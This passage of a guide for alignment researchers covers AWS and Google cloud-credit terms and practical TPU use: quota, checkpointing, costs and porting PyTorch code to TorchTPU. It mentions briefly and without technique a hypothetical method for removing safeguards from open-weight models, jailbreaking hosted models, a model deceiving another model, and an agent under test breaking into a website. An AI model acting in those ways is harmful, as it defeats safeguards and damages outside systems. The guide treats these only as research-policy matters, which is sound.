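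Providers can also withdraw credit early. AWS reserves the right to cancel it at any time and states no notice period, and Google's older FAQ reserves a right to revoke awards. If a recipient breaks the terms, AWS can void the credit and demand repayment of any already used. Under the Customer Agreement, its general cloud contract, AWS (2026) can also suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the use creates a security risk or could expose it to liability. It can close any account with 30 days' notice. After an ordinary closure, customers who have paid all their bills have another 30 days to collect their data, but AWS does not promise this when it closes an account for cause. Anyone working on donated compute should copy checkpoints, recorded activations and logs to another provider as they work.

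Both companies can change their general terms by posting a new version. Google has already replaced the acceptable-use policy it issued on 9 February (Google, 2026). Researchers should save a dated copy of every document on the day they accept the terms.

### Publicity and confidentiality

Google expects TRC participants to publish their work, give feedback and follow its AI Principles, the company's general commitments on AI. Papers, open-source code and blog posts all count as publication, and Google sets no deadline or minimum, so a blog post about a failed experiment would qualify. Google recommends but does not require a particular wording for the acknowledgement.

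AWS gives recipients instructions that appear to conflict. The credit terms forbid any "public disclosure regarding Promotional Credit" without prior written consent, but in its guidance on acknowledgements, AWS asks recipients to name the AWS Cloud Credit for Research programme in publications, websites and data sets. *The AWS Cloud Credit for Research*, Cloud-SPAN's training guide for researchers, repeats the request without mentioning consent.

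The most sensible reading is that AWS's published request counts as written consent for a plain acknowledgement that names the programme, but not for a press release or a post about the size of the award. No AWS document confirms this, but the Customer Agreement supports it indirectly. The agreement bans any "public communication" about a customer's use of AWS services. Read literally, this would stop every customer from writing that an experiment ran on AWS, and AWS can hardly enforce that while asking researchers to thank it in print. Emailing the programme the exact wording of the acknowledgement for approval would remove the doubt. AWS separately forbids recipients from implying that it sponsors or endorses them, and it may name recipients publicly without asking again.

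If AWS gives a team credit for an agreed project and the team does the work for a government body, including a public university, the team must tell that body in writing how much credit AWS gave and pass on the full value. A contractor who tests models for a government AI institute could fall under this rule.

The AWS credit terms require recipients to keep "in strict confidence" anything they discover about AWS's "Service Offerings" through using them, including information about security. This duty has no end date and no exception for facts that are already public. The Customer Agreement has a narrower duty, which covers non-public information that AWS or its partners disclose to the customer. It exempts what the customer worked out independently and ends five years after the contract does. The credit clause's scope is uncertain, partly because the credit terms take their definitions from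 the Customer Agreement, and the June 2026 version of that agreement defines "Services" but not "Service Offerings".

Taken literally, the clause would stop a recipient from reporting that a training job ran slowly on Trainium. AWS probably doesn't intend that, since it gives research credit for such comparisons. In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) also lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat them. Ordinary speed and cost figures in a methods section therefore carry little risk.

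AWS is much more restrictive about services in preview, which it offers for testing before general release. It treats observations about them, and even their existence, as confidential, and lets users use those observations only to evaluate the service for themselves. A researcher who gets early access to a new chip should therefore not base a paper on it.

### A result too hazardous to publish

Google's publication duty for TRC has no exception for hazardous findings. Suppose a researcher finds a cheap way to remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the full recipe would mainly help attackers. Keeping the whole project secret would conflict with the duty. But Google doesn't specify how much detail a publication must contain, so a paper that reports how well the attack works and which defences reduce it, and withholds the recipe, would probably be enough. Before using the quota,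 the researcher should tell the TRC team what the paper will leave out, while it is still easy to move the project elsewhere.

AWS's credit terms do not require recipients to publish, but the promises in the application matter more. According to Cloud-SPAN, applicants must include a plan for sharing the tools, data or other resources the project creates, and if a recipient agrees on milestones with AWS, the credit depends on completing them. An applicant who expects dangerous results can promise to release the evaluation code and say that the team will decide whether to release model weights after a safety review. The Google Cloud research credit suits this kind of work better, because Google's March 2026 terms tie it to the described project without requiring publication.

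The proposal can also become public. When Microsoft (2023) invited proposals for its Accelerating Foundation Models Research programme, it accepted no duty to keep them confidential and reserved the right to publicise their content. That programme has ended, but it's unwise to put dangerous details in any vendor's application form.

### Experiments that produce harmful text

Alignment researchers often need harmful text. For example, a team studying emergent misalignment trains a model to give bad advice and then collects hundreds of bad answers. Whether the vendor allows this depends mostly on who provides the model.

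If the researcher loads an open-weight model onto a rented AWS machine, the main document is the *Acceptable Use Policy* (AWS, 2021). Its few prohibitions include illegal activity, encouraging violence or other serious harm, and content that promotes child sexual abuse, which is forbidden whatever the purpose of the study. Bad medical advice that stays in a results file fits none of them. When AWS judges a possible violation, it may consider the customer's processes for preventing and removing prohibited content, so a written protocol for storage and access would help the researcher's case. If AWS objects to material, it normally allows two business days for removal before it acts.

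The same policy forbids using AWS to violate the security of any computer system. The Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, so a researcher is responsible if a model under test breaks into an outside website. Experiments on agents should therefore run without internet access.

AWS is much stricter about models that it hosts. Its *Responsible AI Policy* (AWS, 2025) forbids users of its AI services to "intentionally circumvent safety filters" or to prompt models to act against its policies. The policy has no stated research exemption, so trying to jailbreak a model on Bedrock is clearly forbidden without separate permission, even to measure the model's robustness. AWS also says that Bedrock may automatically scan for violations, including violations of the model developer's rules. The policy applies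 to AI services "that we provide", which probably excludes an open-weight model that a researcher installs on a bare rented machine, though AWS does not say so.

The policy is less clear on deception research with hosted models. It bans use "for intentional disinformation or deception", which plainly covers a campaign to mislead the public. The ban is harder to apply to a test in which one model lies to another and no person is misled. A researcher should get AWS's written view before spending credit on such research.

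The Service Terms also bar customers from using AWS's AI services to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model", unless the service permits it. Without that permission, researchers can't use a Bedrock model to write the synthetic stories for a pretraining study like that of Tice and colleagues, or the bad advice for a fine-tuning study. Under this clause, they can still use a Bedrock model to grade answers, as long as nobody trains on the grades. Generating text to train a probe is a borderline case, because a probe is a very small model.

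Google's rules also depend on who provides the model. As of June 2026, the *Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy* forbids illegal activity, encouraging violence and distributing malicious software, but it does not forbid producing offensive or harmful text with a customer's own model. TRC users must also follow Google's AI Principles, which are broad enough for Google to object to a particular experiment, so a researcher who plans to train a deliberately dangerous model should describe it to the TRC team first.

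Services that run Google's own generative models can also be subject to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* include it for one such product. The policy bans hate speech, content that facilitates violence, and attempts to get around safety filters. Unlike AWS, Google says it "may make exceptions" on educational, scientific and other grounds. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* confirms that it added this language with some academic uses in mind.

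Google decides when to grant the exception, and the policy gives no procedure for requesting it. The exception also does not change the *Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans customers from testing Google's services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless their contract expressly permits it. Google probably had security attacks in mind, but the wording also covers a safety evaluation of a Google model on Google Cloud. An evaluator should ask for permission under both policies.

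According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers. It notifies the user when it confirms one, and repeated violations can lead to limits on the user's whole Google account. Users can appeal, and a researcher with written permission will have a much stronger case than one who only points to the scientific exception.

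### A fault in the vendor's own service

Some studies uncover faults in the cloud company's own products, such as a safety filter that is easy to bypass or a machine that exposes another customer's data. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS asks researchers to report a potential security problem within 72 hours and to give it reasonable time to fix the problem before they publish. They may test only their own accounts or accounts they have permission to test. The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program* reported in September 2024 that researchers could submit reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The programme pays no bounty but has a safe harbour, usually a promise not to take legal action against people who act in good faith.

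This process assumes that researchers will eventually publish, but the credit terms require secrecy about the security of AWS's services, with no end date. AWS does not explain which rule takes priority, so a recipient who publishes after AWS has fixed the fault may still break the credit terms. Paying separately for the security work may not help, because the duty falls on the person who accepted the credit, whatever account they use. The researcher should ask AWS for consent when submitting the report, or leave the security work to a collaborator who has never accepted credit.

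A TRC user who happens to notice that a chip returns wrong numbers can report it as part of the feedback Google asks for and then describe it in a paper, since the TRC FAQ doesn't require secrecy. But Google forbids projects designed to find weaknesses in its cloud unless they have express permission. A systematic comparison of numerical errors on TPUs and GPUs falls between these two cases. It tests the service for limitations, but it also produces feedback of the kind TRC participants owe Google, so the TRC team would probably approve it if the researcher asked first.

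## Running experiments on TPU Research Cloud quota

Google had closed TRC's public application form by the end of May 2026, but some researchers may still hold an allocation, usually with 30 days to use it. The main difficulties are getting chips and saving work before Google takes the chips back.

### Reading the welcome email

The approval email, usually with the subject "Welcome to the TPU Research Cloud", lists the types of TPU granted, the number of chips of each type, the zone where they can be used, and whether they are on-demand or spot. A zone is one of Google's data-centre locations, such as us-central1-a in Iowa. *tpu-trc-quickstart*, lijiajie-git's original version of the awesomeskills.dev guide, advises users to put these details in a table before typing any command, because each grant is valid only in its own zone.

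Google supplies linked TPU chips in groups called slices, and the number at the end of a slice's name counts different things in different TPU generations. For v5e and v6e, it counts chips, so a v6e-64 has 64 chips. For v5p, v4 and older generations, it counts cores, and each chip has two, so a v4-32 has 16 chips spread over four machines.

A request in a zone outside the grant might run at full price. In lijiajie-git's experience such requests always fail, but Google Cloud gives ordinary projects some default v5e and v6e quota in each zone, so one could succeed. topshot.pages.dev's *Tpu/pricing*, a copy of Google's price list from December 2025, lists v5e at $1.20 per chip-hour in Iowa. At that rate a 64-chip slice costs $76.80 an hour, or more than $1,800 a day.

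If the email lists both on-demand and spot quota, long training runs should use the on-demand chips, since Google doesn't reclaim those. Short jobs that are easy to repeat can use spot chips.

### Queuing for chips

Quota doesn't reserve chips, so a researcher with quota for 64 may find them all in use by other customers. Google usually handles such shortages with a queue, to which the researcher submits a request specifying the zone, slice type, software version and whether the machines are spot or on-demand. Google Cloud marks the request as waiting, then as provisioning while it assembles the machines, then as active, when the slice belongs to the project until the user deletes it or Google reclaims it. In lijiajie-git's experience, the wait lasts from minutes to hours, and provisioning can stall for more than two hours and still succeed.

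Some users are unable to run experiments on their quota. In *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, gzhu06 described requesting a v3-256 slice (128 chips) from Sunday onwards and getting "no capacity" every time, after months without trouble. The participant in *Cannot use listed and ready TPU from VM for pretraining* got one v3 device, down from five, and could not connect a training script to it, although Google listed the device as ready and healthy. These reports show that a grant can be nearly unusable, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because both concern an old generation of chip and people who get their chips without trouble rarely post about it.

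A researcher with quota in several zones can queue in all of them at once, because each zone has its own pool and limit. A second request of the same type in the same zone doesn't help. When one request succeeds, the researcher should delete the others immediately, or a second slice may start and incur charges while idle.

Requesting smaller slices also helps. Many alignment experiments consist of separate small jobs, and sixteen four-chip slices of v6e use the same quota as one 64-chip slice. Google can probably find four free chips more easily than 64 linked ones, and losing one small slice stops only one job. A four-chip slice has 128 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the larger of Kaczér and colleagues' models (32 billion parameters) at 16-bit precision. A single large slice makes sense for training a model from scratch or for a model too big for four chips.

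Since June 2026, researchers have also been able to create TPUs through Compute Engine, Google's general service for renting machines, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*. The older interface, which includes the queue, now gets only bug fixes and security updates, and Compute Engine supports only v5p, v6e and the newer TPU7x, as Google Cloud's *TPU resources in Compute Engine* stated in October 2026. Researchers with v4 or v5e quota therefore still need the queue or Google's container service. Those with v6e quota can use either interface, but scripts written for one don't work with the other, so a 30-day quota period is a bad time to switch.

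### Connecting to the slice and starting a run

A 64-chip v5e or v6e slice consists of 16 machines, called hosts, with four chips each. The user has to install the same software and start the same program on every host.

By default, a Google project may use only eight external internet addresses per region, so a request for a slice with 16 hosts fails because each host needs one. To avoid this, lijiajie-git recommends giving the hosts internal addresses only and setting up a gateway through which they can download software. Without the gateway, the installation script can report success when it has installed nothing. These network settings affect everyone in the project, so a student using a laboratory's shared project should ask the project's owner before changing them.

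Installing packages one at a time on many machines is risky. One user installed JAX, Google's library for writing neural network code, but forgot its companion library optax, and the program crashed on all 16 hosts. Listing every required package in a single file avoids this. SkyPilot's *Cloud TPU* describes a free tool that copies the files to every host and runs the setup and training commands on each, which the researcher would otherwise do by hand. Logging in to all 16 hosts at once often fails, so lijiajie-git limits connections to eight at a time.

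The program on each host must also call a JAX function that connects it to the others. Otherwise, JAX will detect only that host's four chips. Testing first on a slice with one host, or on the free chips in Colab, uses much less compute than finding such mistakes on 64 chips.

### What Google still bills

TRC covers the chips. The researcher pays for disks, stored files and data sent out of Google's network.

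Sources disagree about whether the host machines are billed separately from the TPUs. lijiajie-git lists their processors and memory as charged, and according to Google's FAQ, participants should expect to use small n1-standard-2 machines to drive their TPUs. Google's billing documents suggest there is no separate charge. In the December 2025 price list, a v4 host with its four chips costs $12.88 an hour, which is exactly four times the listed chip price of $3.22, so the machine adds nothing. Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* likewise identifies v6e usage by chip type and region, with entries such as "TpuV6e running in Columbus".

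The FAQ's advice probably dates from an older system. Users of the first Cloud TPUs could not log in to the host, so they rented a separate n1 machine to communicate with it. An archived copy of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* lists this machine separately at $0.095 an hour. In June 2021 Google began letting users log in to the host directly, which made the extra machine unnecessary. Anyone who rents one today because of the FAQ will waste about $68 a month.

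The cost of the hosts also makes lijiajie-git's version unlikely. The 16 hosts of a 64-chip v6e slice have a total of 2,880 virtual processors. At the old n1 price they would cost about $137 an hour, or nearly $100,000 a month, whereas Google calls the remaining costs of TRC "generally minimal". The hosts almost certainly come free with the chips. The researcher should still check the billing report after the first day and write to the TRC team if it shows a charge for the hosts.

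The disks are then the largest charge. Each host had a 100-gigabyte boot disk as of July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Attach durable block storage to a TPU VM*, so 16 hosts have 1,600 gigabytes. The disk type that v5e uses cost $0.10 per gigabyte a month in Taiwan and $0.13 in Tokyo, according to a 2025 copy of *Persistent Disk Pricing in Google Cloud Regions*. The table prices a v5e-64 slice running continuously for 30 days. Its storage rate is implied by the high-stakes probe study, in which 414 gigabytes cost less than $10 a month. The amounts of data and the price of downloads are assumptions.

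| Item | Basis | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 boot disks | 1,600 GB at $0.10 to $0.13 | $160 to $208 |
| Checkpoints and data in cloud storage | 1,000 GB at $0.024 or less | Up to $24 |
| Downloads out of Google's network | 200 GB at an assumed $0.12 | $24 |
| Host machines | Included in the chip price | $0 |
| 46,080 chip-hours of v5e | $1.20 each on demand | $0 under TRC, otherwise $55,296 |

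The researcher would pay roughly $210 to $260, which a funder could easily cover. Renting the chips would cost $27,648, more than a hundred times as much, even at Google's cheaper Flex-start rate for v5e ($0.60 per chip-hour in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*).

The actual bill could be lower. Google Cloud's *Storage options for TPU data* listed a default boot disk of 10 gigabytes in September 2026, perhaps because it describes machines created through Compute Engine. Disks that small would cost about $20 in total. Google charges for boot disks only while they exist, so the disks for a spot slice that runs half the time cost half as much. A v6e slice uses a newer type of disk, which is priced separately.

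Storing old checkpoints can cost more than everything else combined. To be able to resume training, a program has to save the model's parameters and the optimiser's running averages. In a common setup, these take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Saving every 27 minutes for half a month produces 800 checkpoints totalling 67 terabytes, which would cost up to $1,600 a month to store. Keeping only the latest three costs about $6 a month.

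lijiajie-git found that disabling billing on a project makes the whole TPU service unavailable to it, even though the free quota is still there. This is probably because a TPU needs a host and a boot disk, and Google won't create a billable disk for a project with no active billing account. An expired card can therefore end a free experiment, as can an automatic spending cap that disables billing, so alerts are a better choice than such a cap for TRC users.

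### When Google takes the machines back

Google gives 30 seconds' warning before it reclaims a spot TPU, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. It is testing a 120-second notice for some other spot machines, but not for TPUs, according to *Manage TPU Spot VMs*. Users can't restart a reclaimed TPU and have to create a new one. lijiajie-git considers the 30-second warning unreliable and reports that spot slices last a few hours on average.

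Thirty seconds is too short for an emergency save of a large model. Saving the 84 gigabytes in that time would require writing 2.8 gigabytes per second, even if the warning came on time. Google's automatic checkpoint option doesn't solve the problem, because its five-minute grace period applies only to planned maintenance. The program has to save regularly because it could be stopped at any time.

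On a 64-chip slice, losing one host ends the whole job. The chips exchange results at every training step, so when a host fails and its four chips drop out, the other 60 cannot continue. By default, JAX then stops the program on every host. Google does not replace the missing machine within the slice, so the researcher has to delete the request and queue again for all 16 hosts.

Large slices therefore fail more often than small ones. If each host failed independently once every 48 hours on average, a job on 16 hosts would fail every three hours on average. This applies to on-demand slices too, since hardware and software can fail without Google reclaiming anything.

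Checkpoints should go to a cloud storage bucket, which remains after the slice is gone. Local files are lost when Google reclaims a machine, and extra disks can only be attached as read-only on a slice with several hosts. Machines in other zones can read the same bucket, so a job interrupted in one zone can continue in another where the researcher has quota.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes the work done since the last save. The standard approximation, often called Young's formula, balances the two. Let S be the time one save takes, T the running time between saves and M the average time between interruptions. Saving takes up a share S/T of the running time. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, which is a share T/(2M). The total loss is

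S/T + T/(2M).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × S × M).

Suppose a save takes 2 minutes and interruptions come every 3 hours on average. Both figures are assumptions, though the second fits lijiajie-git's "few hours". Then T = √(2 × 2 × 180) = √720, or about 27 minutes. Saving takes 7.5% of the running time and repeating lost work takes another 7.5%, so about 15% is lost.

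The interval doesn't have to be exact. Saving every 15 minutes loses 17.5% and saving every hour loses 20%. The researcher should measure the save time in the first run and recalculate the interval, since S may be far from 2 minutes for another model. The formula assumes that interruptions come at random and that T is short compared with M. If a slice usually lasts only 20 minutes, smaller jobs will help more than a better interval.

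Saving in the background reduces the lost time considerably. Orbax, a checkpoint library for JAX, can copy the model's state and write it to storage while training continues. If training pauses for only 10 seconds per save, the best interval between saves falls to about 8 minutes and the lost time to about 4%. Interruptions that arrive before a two-minute background write has finished waste another 1%. Every host has to take part in each save, because if one pauses to write a file while the others carry on, they fall out of step and the chips can halt.

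Probe studies and short fine-tuning runs don't need the formula. Copying the results to the bucket after each job is enough, since an interruption then loses at most the job in progress. Only longer runs, such as the reinforcement learning in *AVCORP*, need full checkpoints.

### How many chip-hours are left

A grant of 64 chips for 30 days provides at most 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 chip-hours. If the researcher holds chips for half of that time and loses 15% of the held time to saving and repeated work, 46,080 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 19,584 usable chip-hours remain, or 42.5% of the total.

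The 50% is an assumption, and the result depends on it more than on anything else. It corresponds to slices that last three hours and take another three hours to replace. The table shows how the result changes with the wait if everything else stays the same.

| Average wait for a new slice | Share of the month with chips | Usable chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 29,376 |
| 3 hours | 50% | 19,584 |
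| 9 hours | 25% | 9,792 |

In the middle case, Google interrupts the job four times a day, or 120 times in the month. Restarting it by hand that often, day and night, is impractical, so the researcher needs a script that detects each interruption, queues again, reinstalls the software and resumes from the last checkpoint. If this takes 15 minutes after each new slice arrives, it uses another 8% of the running time, leaving about 17,700 usable chip-hours. All these figures assume that the code works on the first day.

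The type of chip matters just as much, because a v5e chip at peak speed does about a fifth of the arithmetic of a Trillium chip. That makes 19,584 hours on v5e equivalent to about 4,200 on Trillium. That many hours on either chip should be enough for a fine-tuning study like Kaczér and colleagues', which took about 1,000 GPU-hours. Even on Trillium, 19,584 hours would fall slightly short of one of Tice and colleagues' 20,000-hour training runs.

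### Finishing, and fixing what goes wrong

When the last run ends, the researcher should copy the results out, delete the queue request and its machines, and then list the remaining disks in the zone. Google normally deletes boot disks with their machines but advises users to check. In a shared project, researchers should delete only their own resources, because a colleague's slice that looks idle may hold an unfinished experiment.

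The error message from a failed request usually shows whether trying again can help. A shortage of chips may pass in an hour, but a billing or quota problem will stop every later request until someone fixes it. The table lists the failures TRC users are most likely to encounter, mostly from lijiajie-git's field notes.

| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No more capacity" in the zone | Other customers hold the chips | Delete the request and queue in another granted zone |
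| Permission denied, with a mention of billing | Inactive billing account | Reactivate billing before queuing again |
| Quota limit of 0 | Wrong zone or chip type, or an expired grant | Compare the request with the welcome email, then contact the TRC team |
| Error about addresses in use | More hosts than external addresses | Use internal addresses and a gateway |
| Request stuck in provisioning | Google is still assembling the hosts | Wait; Google doesn't allow deletion at this stage |
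| Request suspended | Google reclaimed the slice, or a user suspended it | Delete the request, queue again and resume from the last checkpoint |
| Package missing after a "successful" installation | The hosts can't reach the internet | Set up the gateway and reinstall |
| Program hangs when it counts the chips | It is running on only one host | Start it on every host at once |
| Chips halt during a save | The hosts have fallen out of step | Save in the background, from every host |
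| Program hangs for about five minutes at the end | One host exited before the others | Shut JAX down on all hosts at the same point |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes a field that records whether a user or Google's service caused a request's suspension. The field is worth checking in a shared project, where a colleague's cleanup may have caused it. lijiajie-git found that waiting for a suspended slice to come back is almost always pointless.

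If a shortage lasts for days, a participant needs help from someone at Google. When gzhu06 could not get a large v3 slice, they were told on Google's forum to contact TRC support with the project's timeline, aims and requirements. A participant in this position should write within the first week, list the zones and dates of the failed requests, and ask for a different chip type or zone. The 30-day period continues in the meantime, so it is sensible to keep working on whatever smaller slices are available.

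## Choosing software and moving code between chips

Alignment researchers write most of their code in PyTorch and run it on NVIDIA GPUs. Since October 2026, much of that code also starts on Google's TPUs after a change of a line or two, using TorchTPU, which Google and Meta released to connect PyTorch to the chips. The code often runs slowly until someone adapts it to the way TPUs work. TorchTPU supports ordinary fine-tuning, but its reinforcement learning support is partly in preview, and researchers have to test the interpretability libraries themselves.

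### Why GPU code runs slowly on a TPU

On a GPU, PyTorch normally runs in eager mode. When Python reaches an operation such as a matrix multiplication, PyTorch immediately starts a ready-made program, called a kernel, that accepts inputs of almost any size. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, includes many kernels, and outside programmers have added more, such as FlashAttention.

TPU code goes through the XLA compiler, which turns a long series of operations, often a whole training step, into one program. This lets XLA merge operations and overlap calculation with communication between chips. But XLA normally fixes the size of every input when it compiles, so an input of a different size requires compiling again, which can take minutes for a large model.

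Texts vary in length, so this affects nearly every experiment on language models. GPU code usually pads each batch with blank tokens to the length of its longest text. For batches of eight texts, the table compares that approach with padding each batch to the shortest of three fixed lengths that fits (128, 256 or 512 tokens).

| Batch | Longest text | Padded to the longest text | Padded to a fixed length |
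|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 tokens | Compile for 8 × 131 | Compile for 8 × 256 |
| 2 | 207 tokens | Compile for 8 × 207 | Reuse the 8 × 256 program |
| 3 | 86 tokens | Compile for 8 × 86 | Compile for 8 × 128 |
| 4 | 240 tokens | Compile for 8 × 240 | Reuse the 8 × 256 program |

Across a dataset of 1,000 batches, the longest text in each batch might come in 300 different lengths. If each compilation takes a minute, the GPU-style script compiles for five hours and the fixed-length script for three minutes. But fixed lengths make the chip waste some arithmetic on padding. In batch 1, at least 125 of every 256 positions (49%) are padding. Sorting the texts by length before batching them reduces this waste.

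Generating text is harder because each new token lengthens the text, so a simple loop would have to compile a new program for every token. TPU code avoids this by reserving space for the longest allowed answer and filling it gradually. Reducing recompilation was a main goal for Google's compiler team in April 2026, according to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026).

Some operations, such as `masked_select` and `nonzero`, produce outputs whose size depends on the data (*TorchTPU*, conference slides by van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026). Both pick out the entries of a table that meet a condition. Probe code often does this to drop padding before averaging a model's activations. Multiplying the padded positions by zero and dividing the sum by the number of real tokens gives the same average and keeps the sizes fixed.

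GPU kernels don't run on TPUs, so someone has to write a TPU version, usually in Pallas, JAX's language for kernels. A model's design can also favour GPUs. Many models split their attention calculation into pieces of 64 numbers, while current TPUs multiply most efficiently at 128 or 256, as Basile and colleagues explain. A team that trains a model from scratch can choose 128, but a team that studies an existing open-weight model has to accept the size its developer chose.

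### JAX and its training libraries

JAX is the most mature way to program a TPU. Researchers write functions that take all their inputs as arguments and return all their outputs, and mark which ones XLA should compile. The fixed-size rule applies from the start, so it causes fewer surprises later. JAX also runs on NVIDIA GPUs, and AWS maintains a version for Trainium.

Most alignment projects can start from an existing JAX library. Google's MaxText suits experiments that keep a standard model design and change the training text, as Tice and colleagues did. Tunix, also from Google, covers the later stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Levanter, which began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, aims to make repeated runs with the same settings produce exactly the same model, even if a run is interrupted. This helps when comparing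 models that differ only in their training text, because restarts don't add other differences. Exact reproducibility doesn't replace repeating the experiment with other random seeds.

Using JAX means rewriting existing code, because most published alignment code is in PyTorch. Hugging Face Transformers, the library most researchers use to load open-weight models, removed its JAX and TensorFlow model code in version 5 and now supports only PyTorch. Late releases of version 4 still contain JAX code but lack many recent models, so MaxText, Tunix and Levanter are better sources of model code for a new JAX project.

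### The older PyTorch route

Google introduced PyTorch/XLA in 2020 as its first compiled version of PyTorch for TPUs. Compilers for AI chips accept only part of what a programmer can write in Python, which *LazyTensor* (Suhan, Libenzi and colleagues, 2021) calls the "language subset problem". PyTorch/XLA addresses this by letting people write ordinary PyTorch and delaying the calculations until the script reaches a synchronising command, when XLA compiles everything that has accumulated. In an example in *PyTorch/XLA 2.4 dev update*, a script takes the cosine of a number and then a sine, and neither is calculated until that command.

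Users often couldn't tell when PyTorch/XLA was running their code and when it was only collecting operations, as PyTorch's *Eager Mode + Compile API* acknowledges. A small calculation left over from preparing the data could slip into the training step, and XLA would then treat the step as new and recompile all of it. Users would notice only a slow run, and they found it hard to discover when and why the recompilation happened. The developers added an experimental eager mode in version 2.4 to reduce the confusion.

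PyTorch's documentation has carried a notice since 6 May 2026 that TorchTPU will replace PyTorch/XLA once TorchTPU is public, and it became public in October. PyTorch/XLA is therefore a poor choice for new projects. A team in the middle of a study can reasonably finish on it with all software versions frozen, since changing libraries halfway could change the results.

### TorchTPU

Basile and colleagues described TorchTPU in April 2026, and *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) announced the open-source release on 20 October. With TorchTPU, PyTorch treats the TPU as an ordinary device, so a script that sends its model to "cuda" can send it to "tpu". The user can choose among four execution modes. The slides by van Greunen and colleagues give the time per training step in each mode for two small models on one TPU.

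| Mode | How it works | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug Eager | Runs one operation and waits for it to finish | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Strict Eager | Runs one operation at a time without waiting | 2.0 s | 0.64 s |
| Fused Eager (DeferAndFuse) | Combines operations into larger pieces as the script runs | 1.4 s | 0.29 s |
| `torch.compile` | Compiles the model's calculations through XLA | 0.85 s | 0.047 s |

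Debug Eager helps to find mismatched sizes, invalid numbers and the operation that ran out of memory. Fused Eager needs no setup, so it suits ordinary research. Compiling made the Gemma step six times as fast as it was in Fused Eager, but the Llama step only 1.6 times as fast. When the Llama model ran across eight chips, compiled mode and Fused Eager both took 25 seconds. A researcher should therefore time a few steps in each mode before spending days getting a model to compile. Google has kept developing the software since these spring measurements, so current times may be shorter.

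TorchTPU's coverage has improved quickly. In the spring, van Greunen and colleagues reported that 2,968 of 4,315 models downloaded from Hugging Face, or 68.8%, ran on it. Of the 1,347 that didn't, 289 needed at least one of 14 operations that TorchTPU lacked, and 19 failed because of bugs in TorchTPU. Most of the others failed because of problems in the test scripts, the test system or the models themselves. By October TorchTPU supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, and Simpson reports that the team had validated the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models.

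These checks show that a model runs, not that it runs fast. Simpson warns that changing one line won't give peak speed, and an independent test by Lukyanenko (2026), *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU*, confirms it. Lukyanenko easily got a puzzle-solving model working on TPUs, but at first training took 1.65 times as long as on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and the search that uses the trained model took 5.7 times as long as an existing JAX version. Lukyanenko then rewrote the attention code, removed the changing sizes and fixed a bug in the step that discards duplicate candidates. After that, training took about as long as on the A100, and each level of the search ran 25% faster than in JAX on the same eight v6e chips, with solutions of the same total length on six test puzzles.

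In December 2026 the most important gap is still support for inputs of changing size. Google has planned a feature called bounded dynamism, which would let one program handle a range of sizes, but Lukyanenko still had to remove changing sizes by hand in November. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that the TPU version of VeRL, a widely used reinforcement learning library, was in preview in October, as was a set of Google tools that help coding agents work with TPUs.

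Researchers with v4 or v5e quota should also check that TorchTPU supports their chip by running a ten-line script on one machine before porting anything. Lukyanenko's test covers v6e, and Google's largest training runs used Ironwood (TPU7x).

### vLLM for generating text

Many alignment experiments only need an open-weight model to answer thousands of prompts. vLLM, an open-source engine that does this, has run on TPUs since 2025. Its earlier TPU version translated every model into JAX, even models written in PyTorch. vLLM's announcement of that version reports about 20% higher throughput than PyTorch/XLA with the same model code. According to the announcement, Google's engineers rewrote some models for TPUs because GPU developers had made design choices that slowed TPUs down, and translating the code couldn't remove them.

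In that version, v5e and v6e chips were verified and v5p was experimental. Serving several fine-tuned variants of one model at once, which would be useful for comparing a dozen models with different induced faults, was also experimental. A researcher can avoid most trouble by picking a model from the project's list of stress-tested ones.

In October 2026 Google and its partners released a PyTorch-native version built on TorchTPU. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that, running Kimi K3 on 16 Ironwood chips, it produced more than 700 tokens per second for one user, against 452 on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The company that ran the test helped build the software and compared its own tuned setup with vLLM's published one. It also wrote special kernels for Kimi K3, so other models may gain less. TorchAX, which translated PyTorch into JAX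 for the earlier version, is due to be retired, according to SemiAnalysis' *TorchTPU* (2026).

### Which alignment tools run on TPUs

**Reading and editing activations.** Researchers who study a model's internals usually rely on hooks, functions that PyTorch calls whenever a layer finishes and that can save or replace the layer's activations. Two popular libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight, make this more convenient. Both should work in TorchTPU's eager modes, because TorchTPU uses ordinary PyTorch tensors (the tables of numbers that hooks receive) and runs the standard Hugging Face models. This is an inference, since none of the integrations that Simpson lists as validated (vLLM, SGLang, TorchTitan, Ray and TorchRec) is an interpretability library. Researchers will probably have to fix lines that assume the device is called "cuda".

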